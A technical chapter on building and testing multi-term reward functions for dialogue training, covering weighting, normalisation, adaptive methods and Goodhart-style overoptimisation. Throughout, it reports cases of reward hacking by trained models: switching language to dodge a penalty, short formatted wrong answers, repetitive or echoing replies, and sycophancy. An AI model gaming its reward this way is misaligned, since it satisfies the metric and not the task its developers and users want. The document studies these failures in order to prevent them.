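A term's weight can be a poor guide to its effect on the total reward. The information-flow term in the 2016 reward by Li and colleagues is minus the log of a cosine, so it rises from 0.105 at a cosine of 0.9 to 4.6 at a cosine of 0.01. With the term's weight of 0.25, that rise adds 1.1 to the total, whereas a plain cosine with the same weight could never change the total by more than 0.5. The term also has no upper limit and is undefined for cosines of zero or below, so a program needs to set a minimum cosine, which determines the term's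 largest possible value. A minimum of 0.01 allows 4.6 before weighting, and a minimum of 0.0001 allows 9.2. Li and colleagues divided their log-probabilities by length but described no other rescaling.

Adding a constant to a term has no effect, because the training program subtracts a baseline. Only the differences between replies to the same message matter. A term's effective weight is therefore its nominal weight times the standard deviation of its scores over those replies. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a version of this for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This common training method samples several replies to one prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage $A$, is the push that each reply receives. For a large group and uncorrelated terms, the theorem with weights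 included becomes

$$\text{corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{w_i\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j (w_j\sigma_j)^2}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of term $i$. If two terms have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the push are 0.20 and 0.98, so training nearly ignores the first.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, not dialogue. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, using one score for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scorer penalised difficult Japanese words, and the model learned to avoid the penalty by writing in English. Average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

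### Normalising each term

The usual correction is to convert each term to standard units before adding:

$$A = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

With equal weights and $K$ uncorrelated terms, each term then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the combined reward, whatever its original scale. In the Japanese task, combining the terms this way raised accuracy slightly, to 0.66, and readability to 0.69. The judge preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time.

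The mean and standard deviation can come from the group of replies to one message or from a fixed sample. Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixed values taken from an older translation data set, and these prevented the exploit about as well as the group values did. They concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. A dialogue designer could score a few thousand replies from the supervised model and keep their mean and standard deviation fixed. This is simple, but the fixed values will no longer fit if the policy's replies or its users' messages start to differ from that sample.

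Normalising within each group adjusts to each term's scale automatically, but it can amplify noise. Suppose four replies have fluency scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. The last reply is 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, as it would be if the scores were 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90. So a term on which the policy already does well still influences training as much as a term with real differences. *SAW* (2026) identifies a related problem with fixed weights, in which fluctuations in a nearly maximised term obscure the signal from terms the model has yet to learn. It adjusts the weights using each term's mean and standard deviation over a batch. Its tests were on tool use and summarisation, not dialogue.

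Normalising the terms separately also preserves information that GRPO loses by normalising the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no rewards and two replies, one of which earns neither reward. GRPO gives the replies pushes of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the better one earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward before adding them doubles the pushes to −1.41 and 1.41 when the better reply earns both. On a tool-use task, normalising separately raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

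Even with normalised terms, changing the weights may not have the intended effect. In a mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and for staying under a length limit, which was much easier to learn than answering correctly. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

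Normalisation also cannot resolve a conflict between terms. If two normalised terms have a correlation of −0.8, each has a correlation of only 0.32 with their sum, compared with 0.71 if they were unrelated. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to prefer long replies with a reward for matching a reference length. Normalised training achieved almost nothing, leaving both scores close to where they had started, though the researchers regard this as the right outcome when both objectives matter.

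### How fluency cancels mutual information

Two common dialogue terms conflict in just this way. A fluency term rewards $\log p(a)$, the log-probability of the reply on its own, while pointwise mutual information subtracts it. With weights $w_f$ for fluency and $w_m$ for mutual information, the sum is

$$w_f \log p(a) + w_m\left[\log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a)\right] = w_m \log p(a \mid q) + (w_f - w_m)\log p(a)$$

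When the two terms have equal weights, the last part disappears, leaving only the probability of the reply given the message. This is ordinary likelihood, the training objective that produced dull replies in the first place.

The invented probabilities used earlier for replies to "How old are you?" show the effect:

| | "I don't know" | "Twenty-five" |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, $\log p(a)$ | −4.6 | −10.8 |
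| Mutual information | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Sum with equal weights | −3.9 | −5.5 |
| Sum with the fluency weight halved | −1.6 | −0.1 |

The ratio of the two weights sets $\lambda$, the penalty on generic replies that Li and colleagues introduced in 2015, because $\lambda = 1 - w_f/w_m$. "Twenty-five" wins if $\lambda$ is above the earlier threshold of 0.26, which means the fluency weight must be less than 74% of the mutual information weight. Some fluency weight is still needed, because without it the garbled reply from the earlier example would come first. If the fluency weight exceeds the mutual information weight, the combined reward favours generic replies even more than ordinary likelihood does.

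The more common mutual information reward, which adds the forward and backward log-probabilities, has the same problem. Combining it with fluency gives $2w_m\log p(a \mid q) + (w_f - w_m)\log p(a)$, plus a constant for each message, and the second term is again zero when $w_f = w_m$.

Exact cancellation requires both terms to use the same length scaling and the same language model, or models that agree. If the models disagree, the difference between their estimates of $\log p(a)$ stays in the sum and rewards text that one model rates more highly than the other. If fluency is an average per word and mutual information is a total, equal weights cancel only a tenth of the penalty on a ten-word generic reply. Using inverse perplexity as the fluency score also prevents exact cancellation, but the fluency term still rewards a high $p(a)$ while the mutual information term penalises it.

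A fluency scorer that conditions on the conversation avoids the cancellation. It rewards $\log p(a \mid q)$, so equal weights give a sum proportional to $2\log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a)$, which is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 0.5. The designer should therefore write out the whole sum and simplify it before training, which takes a few minutes and can reveal that a term has no effect.

### An example that no weights can fix

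The following example is invented. A user writes, "I'd love a dog, but I work long hours." The policy samples three replies, and the scorers rate each from 0 to 1:

| Reply | Topic | Information | Fluency | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could someone walk an older dog for you at lunchtime?" | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.600 |
| "I'd love a dog, but I work long hours too." | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.893 |
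| "That sounds nice." | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.367 |

Only the first reply is helpful, but the second, an echo, has a much higher combined score. No set of non-negative weights can put the helpful reply first, because the echo scores higher on topic coherence, mutual information and fluency. Normalising the terms can't either, because it preserves the order of the replies on each term.

The dull reply is different because it beats the helpful reply only on fluency. If the weights sum to 1 and the other two terms share the rest, the dull reply scores higher than the helpful one when the fluency weight is above 0.625. A designer can avoid this by keeping the fluency weight below that threshold.

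To deal with the echo, the designer needs a term on which the echo scores badly, such as a penalty equal to the share of the reply's words that also appear in the message. This share is 0.9 for the echo, 0.1 for the helpful reply and 0 for the dull one. The helpful reply now beats the echo if the penalty's weight is above 0.367. If the weight is above about 2.33, however, the helpful reply loses enough for its one shared word, "dog", that the dull reply comes first.

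The penalty works until the policy learns to paraphrase. Suppose it samples "You want a dog, although your job fills most days", with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80 and a copied share of 0.2. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the paraphrase gets a combined reward of 0.767 and the helpful reply gets 0.55. A weight above 2.67 would rank the helpful reply above the paraphrase, but the dull reply ranks first at those weights, so no penalty weight puts the helpful reply first.

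The designer could instead penalise similarity of meaning to the message. This would catch the paraphrase but largely cancel the topic term, which rewards the same similarity. A good reply should relate to the message and also add something to the conversation, and none of the three original terms measures what it adds.

Penalties work better when the exploit is easy to define. In a second translation task, Ichihara and colleagues found that 68.7% of a GRPO-trained model's outputs were not in Chinese, the target language. A large penalty for failing a language check reduced this to 1.2%, and the judge's preference for the trained model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. A model can't easily write English that passes as Chinese, but a chatbot can restate a message in many ways.

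*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) added penalties for two exploits in medical question answering. One exploit was to state the answer in the space meant for reasoning, without any reasoning. The method compared the meaning of the text in that space with a list of giveaway phrases, such as "the answer is definitely", and subtracted the highest similarity from the reward if it passed a threshold. This covers more wordings than a literal search, but the policy can still learn wording that scores just below the threshold.

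### The cost of an omitted quality

The example depends on invented scores and flawed scorers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that omitting a quality from the proxy can be harmful even if the proxy measures all the others perfectly. The work is theoretical and isn't specific to dialogue.

In their model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes, and the designer's utility $U$ rises with each one. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy rises with $J < L$ of the attributes and omits the rest. Utility, the proxy and the constraint are all continuous functions.

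The first theorem is that every omitted attribute is at its minimum in any final state that optimisation settles on. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower one slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

Reaching the minimum may not be disastrous, so the second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. It requires that, for every utility level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually reduces utility to $u$ or below, for any level $u$, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough, so the loss has no fixed limit. The condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee would fail for some incomplete proxy.

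Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers value four attributes equally, with the sum of their squares limited to 100. Suppose instead that the attributes are a chatbot's topic coherence, informativeness, fluency and helpfulness, that none can fall below zero, and that the proxy omits helpfulness. If all four start at 4, true utility, which is their sum, is 16. The policy can first raise the three rewarded attributes to 5.3 each without lowering helpfulness, which brings utility to 19.9. After that, it can raise them only by lowering helpfulness. The proxy is highest when the three attributes are at 5.8 each and helpfulness is at zero, by which point utility has fallen to 17.3.

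Training on the incomplete reward has still done some good overall, but stopping earlier would have done more. The final state is better than the start only because helpfulness can't fall below zero. If replies could also be harmful, for example by giving dangerous advice, the loss could be much greater.

The theorem fits dialogue only to the extent that conversational qualities compete for a limited resource. A strict length limit creates some competition, since words that restate the user's subject leave less room for advice. But a weak chatbot can often become more relevant and more helpful at the same time. The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues to the limit, whereas real training stops, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

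Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how a designer can do better by updating the proxy as the state changes. At each update, the proxy should contain the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement while those attributes remain the most valuable, as long as the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the updates. For a dialogue designer, this suggests pausing training to find out which quality people miss most, then revising the terms.

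### When the sum itself causes the failure

A combined reward can also fail even when every term is valid. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this aggregation-induced reward hacking in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. Their clearest example is from mathematical reasoning, not dialogue. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for giving correct answers, using the required format and staying within a length limit. Each reward had the same weight and a maximum of 1.

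Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Each scored 2 out of 3, while a correct answer that broke both the format and length rules scored only 1. All three scorers worked correctly, but their sum rewarded two easy successes more than one difficult one.

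The shortcut is hard to unlearn because the model can learn from correct answers only if it samples them. It sampled eight answers to each problem. If all problems were equally difficult, the chance that none of the eight was correct would be about 9% at the earlier accuracy and 47% at the later one. When no answer is correct, the accuracy term is the same for all eight and has no effect on the update.

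Yuan and colleagues propose adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), which recalculates the weights during training. For each term, it keeps running estimates of the mean $\mu_i$, the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the recent change in the mean, $\Delta_i$. It multiplies three factors:

$$U_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\left(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}\right)\text{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)$$

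The function softplus$(x)$ is $\log(1 + e^x)$, which is smooth and always positive, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Here $\lambda$ controls the effect of variability and is unrelated to the penalty on generic replies. The first factor is large for a term whose mean is below the average across terms, $\bar\mu$. The second is large for an unstable term, and the third is large for one that has stopped improving or is getting worse. Each weight is $K\,U_i/\sum_j U_j$, so the weights average 1.

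Suppose accuracy, format and length are all pass-or-fail rewards, with steady averages of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for each of the other two. With the paper's settings for mathematics ($k_s = k_p = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$), the weight is about 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 for each of the others. A wrong answer that meets the format and length rules then scores 0.27, compared with 2.73 for a correct answer that breaks both.

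The researchers compared AMRP with fixed equal weights and with two simpler adaptive rules. The table gives averages over three sets of mathematics problems, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Raised for the fastest-improving term | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
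| Raised for the lowest-scoring term | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

AMRP had the highest accuracy but the lowest average of the three scores among the trained models. The fixed-weight model's average was 8.6 points higher than AMRP's, even though that model solved far fewer problems and did worse than it had before training. An equal-weight average has the same fault that caused the failure, so a designer who uses one to choose between trained models may select the model that exploited the reward.

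Despite AMRP's gain, about 30% of its answers broke the format rule. The researchers attribute this to difficult problems, where long reasoning can reach the length limit before the model closes its answer. On a second model, with 7 billion parameters, fixed weights did not cause a collapse. Accuracy rose from 8.49 to 15.87 with fixed weights and to 18.60 with AMRP.

Changing the training algorithm alone recovered most of the accuracy lost under GRPO. With fixed weights, the 4-billion-parameter model reached an accuracy of 52.54 using the per-term normalisation from *GDPO* and 54.34 using PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. AMRP raised these to 57.24 and 57.79.

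The second setting was question answering with citations, with rewards for correctness and citation quality. The 4-billion-parameter model's correctness was 37.14 before training, 38.38 with fixed weights and 43.70 with AMRP. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 33.74, 37.42 and 65.72. Citation scores also rose. Most of the Llama model's gain came from one data set, where correctness went from 14.83 with fixed weights to 65.33 with AMRP. An automatic scorer measured correctness in both training and testing, so without human ratings it's unclear how much of that gain reflects better answers.

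AMRP showed the smallest benefit in the third setting, open-ended instructions, which is the closest to dialogue. A reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The average for the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 57.91 before training to 78.92 with fixed weights and 79.50 with AMRP. The Llama model's average rose from 77.75 to 81.01 with fixed weights and 81.55 with AMRP. Yuan and colleagues explain that these three scores tend to rise together, which leaves little imbalance to correct. The same reward model provided both the training and test scores, and most of the paper's results come from single training runs.

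AMRP also assumes that every score should be high, which is false for some dialogue terms. Inverse perplexity, for example, is far lower for human text than for text full of loops. A chatbot that wrote like a person would therefore score poorly on fluency, and AMRP would push it harder towards loops. AMRP could not fix the dog example either, because its weights are never negative. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not validate the rewards.

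Other adaptive methods have a similar limit, because changing the weights cannot remove a real conflict between objectives. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) found that two such methods consistently beat fixed weights, but the gains were limited for models in which shorter answers were also less accurate.

### Adaptive weights in a dialogue task

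*Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (2024) provides the most direct evidence from dialogue. Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues trained a small model to write reflections, which are replies that restate or interpret what a client has told a counsellor. The reward combined a classifier's score for reflection quality, inverse perplexity for fluency, and a coherence score from a classifier trained to reject randomly chosen replies.

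Their method, DynaOpt, starts with equal weights and adjusts them with a bandit algorithm, a procedure for choosing repeatedly among options whose benefits are uncertain. At intervals, the algorithm either raises the weight of one term or leaves the weights alone. It becomes more likely to repeat choices that were followed by an improvement in the combined scores on held-out conversations. A second version, C-DynaOpt, also uses the current weights and scores to make each choice. The researchers compared both versions with fixed equal weights and with two methods that train on one term at a time, one taking the terms in rotation and the other using a bandit to choose among them.

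The table gives average changes from the supervised model over five runs. The last column uses edit distance to measure how much the reply's wording differs from the client's, so a fall means more copying.

| Method | Reflection | Fluency | Coherence | Difference from client's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One term at a time, in rotation | −5.02% | +11.36% | +5.51% | −8.75% |
| One term at a time, chosen by a bandit | −3.03% | +9.54% | +5.42% | −7.00% |
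| Fixed equal weights | +4.48% | +8.13% | +5.36% | −6.28% |
| DynaOpt | +7.80% | +7.03% | +5.02% | −4.90% |
| C-DynaOpt | +6.14% | +8.73% | +5.02% | −5.75% |

Combining the terms at every step raised all three scores, while training on one term at a time lowered reflection quality. This supports using a weighted sum rather than alternating between terms. However, every method made the replies repeat more of the client's words, and the methods with the highest coherence scores produced the most repetition. Five methods are too few to establish a cause, but this pattern would be expected if the coherence classifier rated echoes as coherent. Some repetition is natural in a reflection, though Min and colleagues treat too much as a fault.

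Two counselling experts then rated 100 replies from each of four systems, with scores rescaled to 0–100. Reflection quality averaged 32.10 for DynaOpt, 29.93 for C-DynaOpt, 28.29 for fixed equal weights and 25.30 for the single-term bandit. Fixed weights scored slightly higher than DynaOpt on fluency (60.31 against 59.38) and slightly lower on coherence (62.48 against 63.62). These differences are modest for 100 replies. The experts did not rate the supervised model, so it's unclear from their ratings whether the combined reward improved on it.

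Adding a term to a reward that already works may weaken the original signal. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had looked beneficial individually. The updated model became sycophantic, or too eager to please or agree with users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

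Adding a term to the combined reward can dilute the others, even if the new term is harmless. By the formula for normalised terms, going from three equally weighted, uncorrelated terms to four lowers each original term's correlation with the combined reward from 0.58 to 0.50. A designer who adds a term therefore has to recheck the existing safeguards, including those whose weights haven't changed.

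## Testing whether the combined reward still tracks quality

Training is designed to raise the reward, so a rising reward is no evidence that conversations are getting better. A designer needs separate checks. A sensible order is to train on each term alone, then with each term removed in turn, plot every term during training, track some measures kept out of the reward, read the highest-scoring replies, and have people judge whole conversations.

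### Training on one term at a time

Mesgar and colleagues ran several of these checks on a chatbot that had to stay consistent with a PersonaChat profile. Their reward had four terms. The largest, with a weight of 0.40, was persona consistency. It used a classifier that estimates whether a reply follows from a profile fact, contradicts it or does neither. For a profile $P$ and reply $a$, the score is

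$$R_1 = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{f \in P}\left[p_{\text{follows}}(f,a) - 2\,p_{\text{contradicts}}(f,a)\right]$$

Topic coherence, the cosine similarity between the reply and the last message, had a weight of 0.16. The clipped fluency score and the penalty for immediately repeated words each had a weight of 0.22. The researchers also trained a separate policy on each term alone. In the table, F1 measures word overlap with the recorded human replies, and the last three columns show the classifier's outputs.

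| Trained on | F1 | Perplexity | Repetition | Consistent | Neutral | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona consistency | 16.34 | 25.35 | 36.20% | 34.02% | 64.62% | 1.36% |
| Topic cosine | 16.12 | 21.44 | 13.36% | 12.24% | 86.34% | 1.42% |
| Fluency | 12.77 | 4.76 | 12.21% | 0.46% | 99.35% | 0.20% |
| Non-repetition | 17.91 | 21.35 | 1.62% | 3.53% | 95.90% | 0.57% |
| All four, weighted | 20.75 | 12.36 | 9.61% | 14.14% | 84.54% | 1.32% |

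Training on one reward term at a time shows which exploits the other terms must prevent. When trained only on persona consistency, a chatbot whose profile said "i like hunting" answered both a greeting and a question about hobbies with "hunting hunting hunting hunting hunting". The classifier accepts this because it only checks the reply against the profile. The chatbot trained only on fluency had the lowest perplexity and the fewest contradictions, but 99.35% of its replies were neutral, so a low contradiction rate can mean that a chatbot reveals nothing about itself.

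The cosine run looks fairly harmless, but the underlying chatbot's decoder filtered out phrases copied from earlier turns, which may have hidden the echoing that the cosine term encourages. Designers should run single-term tests without such filters, or they may miss an exploit that appears when someone later changes the decoder.

In one control run, all four reward weights were zero, so the policy had nothing to learn and should have stayed close to the supervised model, but its F1 was only 2.04. The cause is unclear, though errors in the critic's estimates of the expected reward may have pushed the policy in random directions. This result is a reason to check the training program before comparing reward terms.

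### Dropping a term

A term that has an obvious effect on its own can still be unnecessary in the combined reward if another term has the same effect. The designer can test this by setting the term's weight to zero and retraining. Mesgar and colleagues tried 30 sets of weights on a held-out tenth of their training data. The two mixes that left out only the fluency score had F1 scores of 15.54 and 17.40, compared with 20.57 for a similar mix of all four terms. This supports keeping the fluency score, although the lower-scoring run also had a higher persona weight (0.60 instead of 0.40). No run dropped only the persona, topic or repetition term, so the tests don't establish the paper's conclusion that every term is necessary.

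The weight search also gives a rough idea of how noisy the F1 scores are. With just the persona and fluency terms, F1 was 16.37 at a fluency weight of 0.30, 19.90 at 0.35 and 16.98 at 0.40. Such a small change in weight is unlikely to have so large an effect, so much of the difference is probably chance. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much.

The researchers chose the mix with the highest F1, but the highest of 30 noisy scores is probably due partly to luck. On the final evaluation set, the combined reward raised F1 only from 17.06 to 17.78, and perplexity worsened slightly, from 21.31 to 22.64. F1 is a proxy, like BLEU, and is no longer an independent check once a designer has used it to pick the weights.

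### Plotting the terms and an outside measure

The total can rise while an important term falls, as accuracy did in the mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Plotting each term separately shows when this happens. Mesgar and colleagues plotted only the total, so their training curves don't show which terms improved.

Quality may not improve even if every term in the reward rises. The designer therefore needs a separate measure of quality, one not used in the reward or to choose its weights, and has to record it throughout training. Human ratings would be ideal but are expensive to collect at every checkpoint. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters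 to predict those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. One method was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

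$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, reinforcement learning reaches a peak gain of 1.8 at a distance of 4.5 and returns to its starting quality at 12.2. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak out to 10.3 and raises it to 3.1. Larger proxy models had a lower $\beta$, so they allowed more optimisation before quality began to fall.

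The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is unreliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. A larger policy started with better replies but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

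These formulas describe learned reward models in one setting, and a hand-written dialogue reward may follow a different curve. The gold model also stands in for human judges, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the design over four rounds, each time retraining the proxy on the latest policy's replies. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, so a designer who retrains a scorer has to plot the curve again.

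### A hand-written reward against a learned one

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, applied the gold-model test to a reward made of simple parts. They called this "reverse reward engineering" because they wanted to reproduce the behaviour of a learned reward model using features that people can understand. The parts included length, measured as the number of words divided by 100; non-repetition, the proportion of three-word sequences that were distinct; and relevance, the similarity between vectors for the question and the reply. Multiplying these scores worked better than adding them. When scores are multiplied, a near-zero score on one part removes most of the benefit of a high score on another.

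The researchers trained a language model on each version. Every 500 steps, they used a 34-billion-parameter gold model to score its answers to 805 prompts. The table gives results for one of their two training sets. GPT-4 judged the win rate and the share of relevant sentences, and the last column shows a score on a range of other language tasks.

| Reward | Rank correlation with gold score | Win rate | Relevant sentences | Other tasks |
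|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | 23.2% | 88.2% | 34.9 |
| Length | −0.58 | 24.1% | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.63 | 41.6% | 81.3% | 13.1 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 41.5% | 84.8% | 22.6 |
| Different rewards by question type | 0.97 | 37.2% | 86.4% | 34.9 |
| Learned reward model, UltraRM-13B | – | 34.1% | 85.1% | 28.8 |
| The gold model | – | 44.0% | 87.3% | 17.3 |

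The version that depends on question type uses the three-part product for open-ended questions. For questions with a fixed answer, it drops the length score and rewards similarity to a reference answer instead.

When length was the only reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the length score kept rising. Kim and Seo note that an earlier study found a benefit from rewarding length but trained for at most 400 steps. A short test run can therefore end before the gold score peaks and make a bad reward look good. Relevance alone didn't raise the gold score, but it helped when combined with the other parts, so failing alone isn't enough reason to reject a term.

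Adding relevance to the reward left the win rate unchanged but raised the score on other tasks from 13.1 to 22.6. Training directly on the gold model produced the highest win rate but halved the score on other tasks. The win rate alone would not have revealed either effect, so it's worth reserving several unrelated measures for evaluation.

The best hand-written reward beat UltraRM on this training set, even though it was much less accurate at picking the preferred reply from fixed pairs (59.5% against 70.6%). On the other set, UltraRM had the higher win rate, 28.0% against 23.4%. Accuracy on fixed pairs is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a reward will work in training. The study used single questions, not conversations, and relied on automatic judges that tend to favour long answers.

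### Why some curves fall

El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that whether quality levels off or falls depends on the scorer's rarest errors. Suppose the proxy score equals quality plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. Bell-curve errors have a light tail, because very large ones are almost impossible.

In this invented example, reply quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One scorer adds normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation to the true quality. The other scores replies perfectly, except that it overrates a random one in 10,000 by tens to thousands of points. The table shows the average quality of the highest-scoring reply, relative to the average of all replies.

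| Replies to choose from | Bell-curve errors | Rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0 |

The second scorer is better for ranking 100 replies because it will probably make no errors. If it ranks 100,000, it will make about ten errors, and the reply with the largest error will rank first regardless of its quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of both results. If errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising quality, provided quality has no upper limit. If the errors have a much heavier tail than quality, expected quality falls back to the average.

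Independence is a poor assumption for dialogue, where a looping reply can be both badly overrated and very bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped it. If quality $G$ and error $\xi$ jointly follow a bell curve and quality varies more than the error, then for a high threshold $m$ on the proxy score $M$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\text{Var}(M)}\,m$$

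The fraction is positive under these conditions, so quality keeps rising even if the errors are related to quality. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, the largest errors tend to fall on the worst replies, and optimisation drives quality to its minimum. Quality falls faster in that example when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so the damage depends on which replies get the errors as well as on their size.

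A designer can check how heavy the reward's tail is by scoring more and more replies from the starting policy and tracking the highest score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of distributions in which the expected highest of $n$ scores grows like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. A $\theta$ of 2 corresponds to a bell curve, and values below 1 mean heavy tails. Going from 100 replies to 10,000 doubles $\log n$, so the highest score should end up about 1.4 times as far above the average if $\theta$ is 2, but four times as far if it is 0.5.

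Kwa and colleagues used other tests on a learned reward model and found that its scores for 16,000 chatbot replies were roughly bell-shaped. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model's errors are light-tailed, and training can lead a policy to produce replies unlike those in the sample. A limited score range doesn't guarantee quality either. Every reward term Mesgar and colleagues used had a maximum, but "hunting hunting hunting" still scored well on persona consistency.

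Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the peak in advance, because the true goal has no exact formula and so neither does the error. They consider a harmful fall a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured are evidence against this, though they tested only two reward models. On either view, dialogue designers have reason to save checkpoints and measure quality during optimisation.

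### Reading the highest-scoring replies

Reading replies takes little effort and can reveal faults that none of the designer's measures cover. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a policy trained for too long on a small proxy model. Asked to name a company that gives back to the community, the policy produced a loop of phrases such as "quality and quality and ensure compliance", which any reader would immediately recognise as faulty. The proxy model scored the reply 7.1, while a larger gold model scored it −0.9.

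The designer should sort replies by reward, because a random sample can easily miss a rare exploit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible replies. The worst makes up only 2% of the model's ordinary output but has the highest reward. Of the other two, the better reply has the higher reward, so reward matches quality in the remaining 98% of the output. A random sample of twenty replies has only a one-in-three chance of including the worst reply, whereas sorting by reward puts it at the top.

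Sorting outputs by each term separately can reveal an exploit before it dominates the total. The designer should also read some complete conversations, because a remark that is reasonable once can be a fault when repeated. The chatbot that Mesgar and colleagues trained on persona consistency alone mentioned repairing aeroplanes in every turn of one sample conversation.

### Asking people

Mesgar and colleagues had seven people judge 100 replies from the supervised chatbot and 100 from the one trained on the full reward. The classifier rows below cover the whole evaluation set.

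| | Supervised | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the profile, by human judges | 43.71% | 52.71% |
| Contradicting, by human judges | 17.71% | 14.00% |
| Consistent, by the classifier | 11.14% | 14.81% |
| Contradicting, by the classifier | 1.82% | 1.75% |
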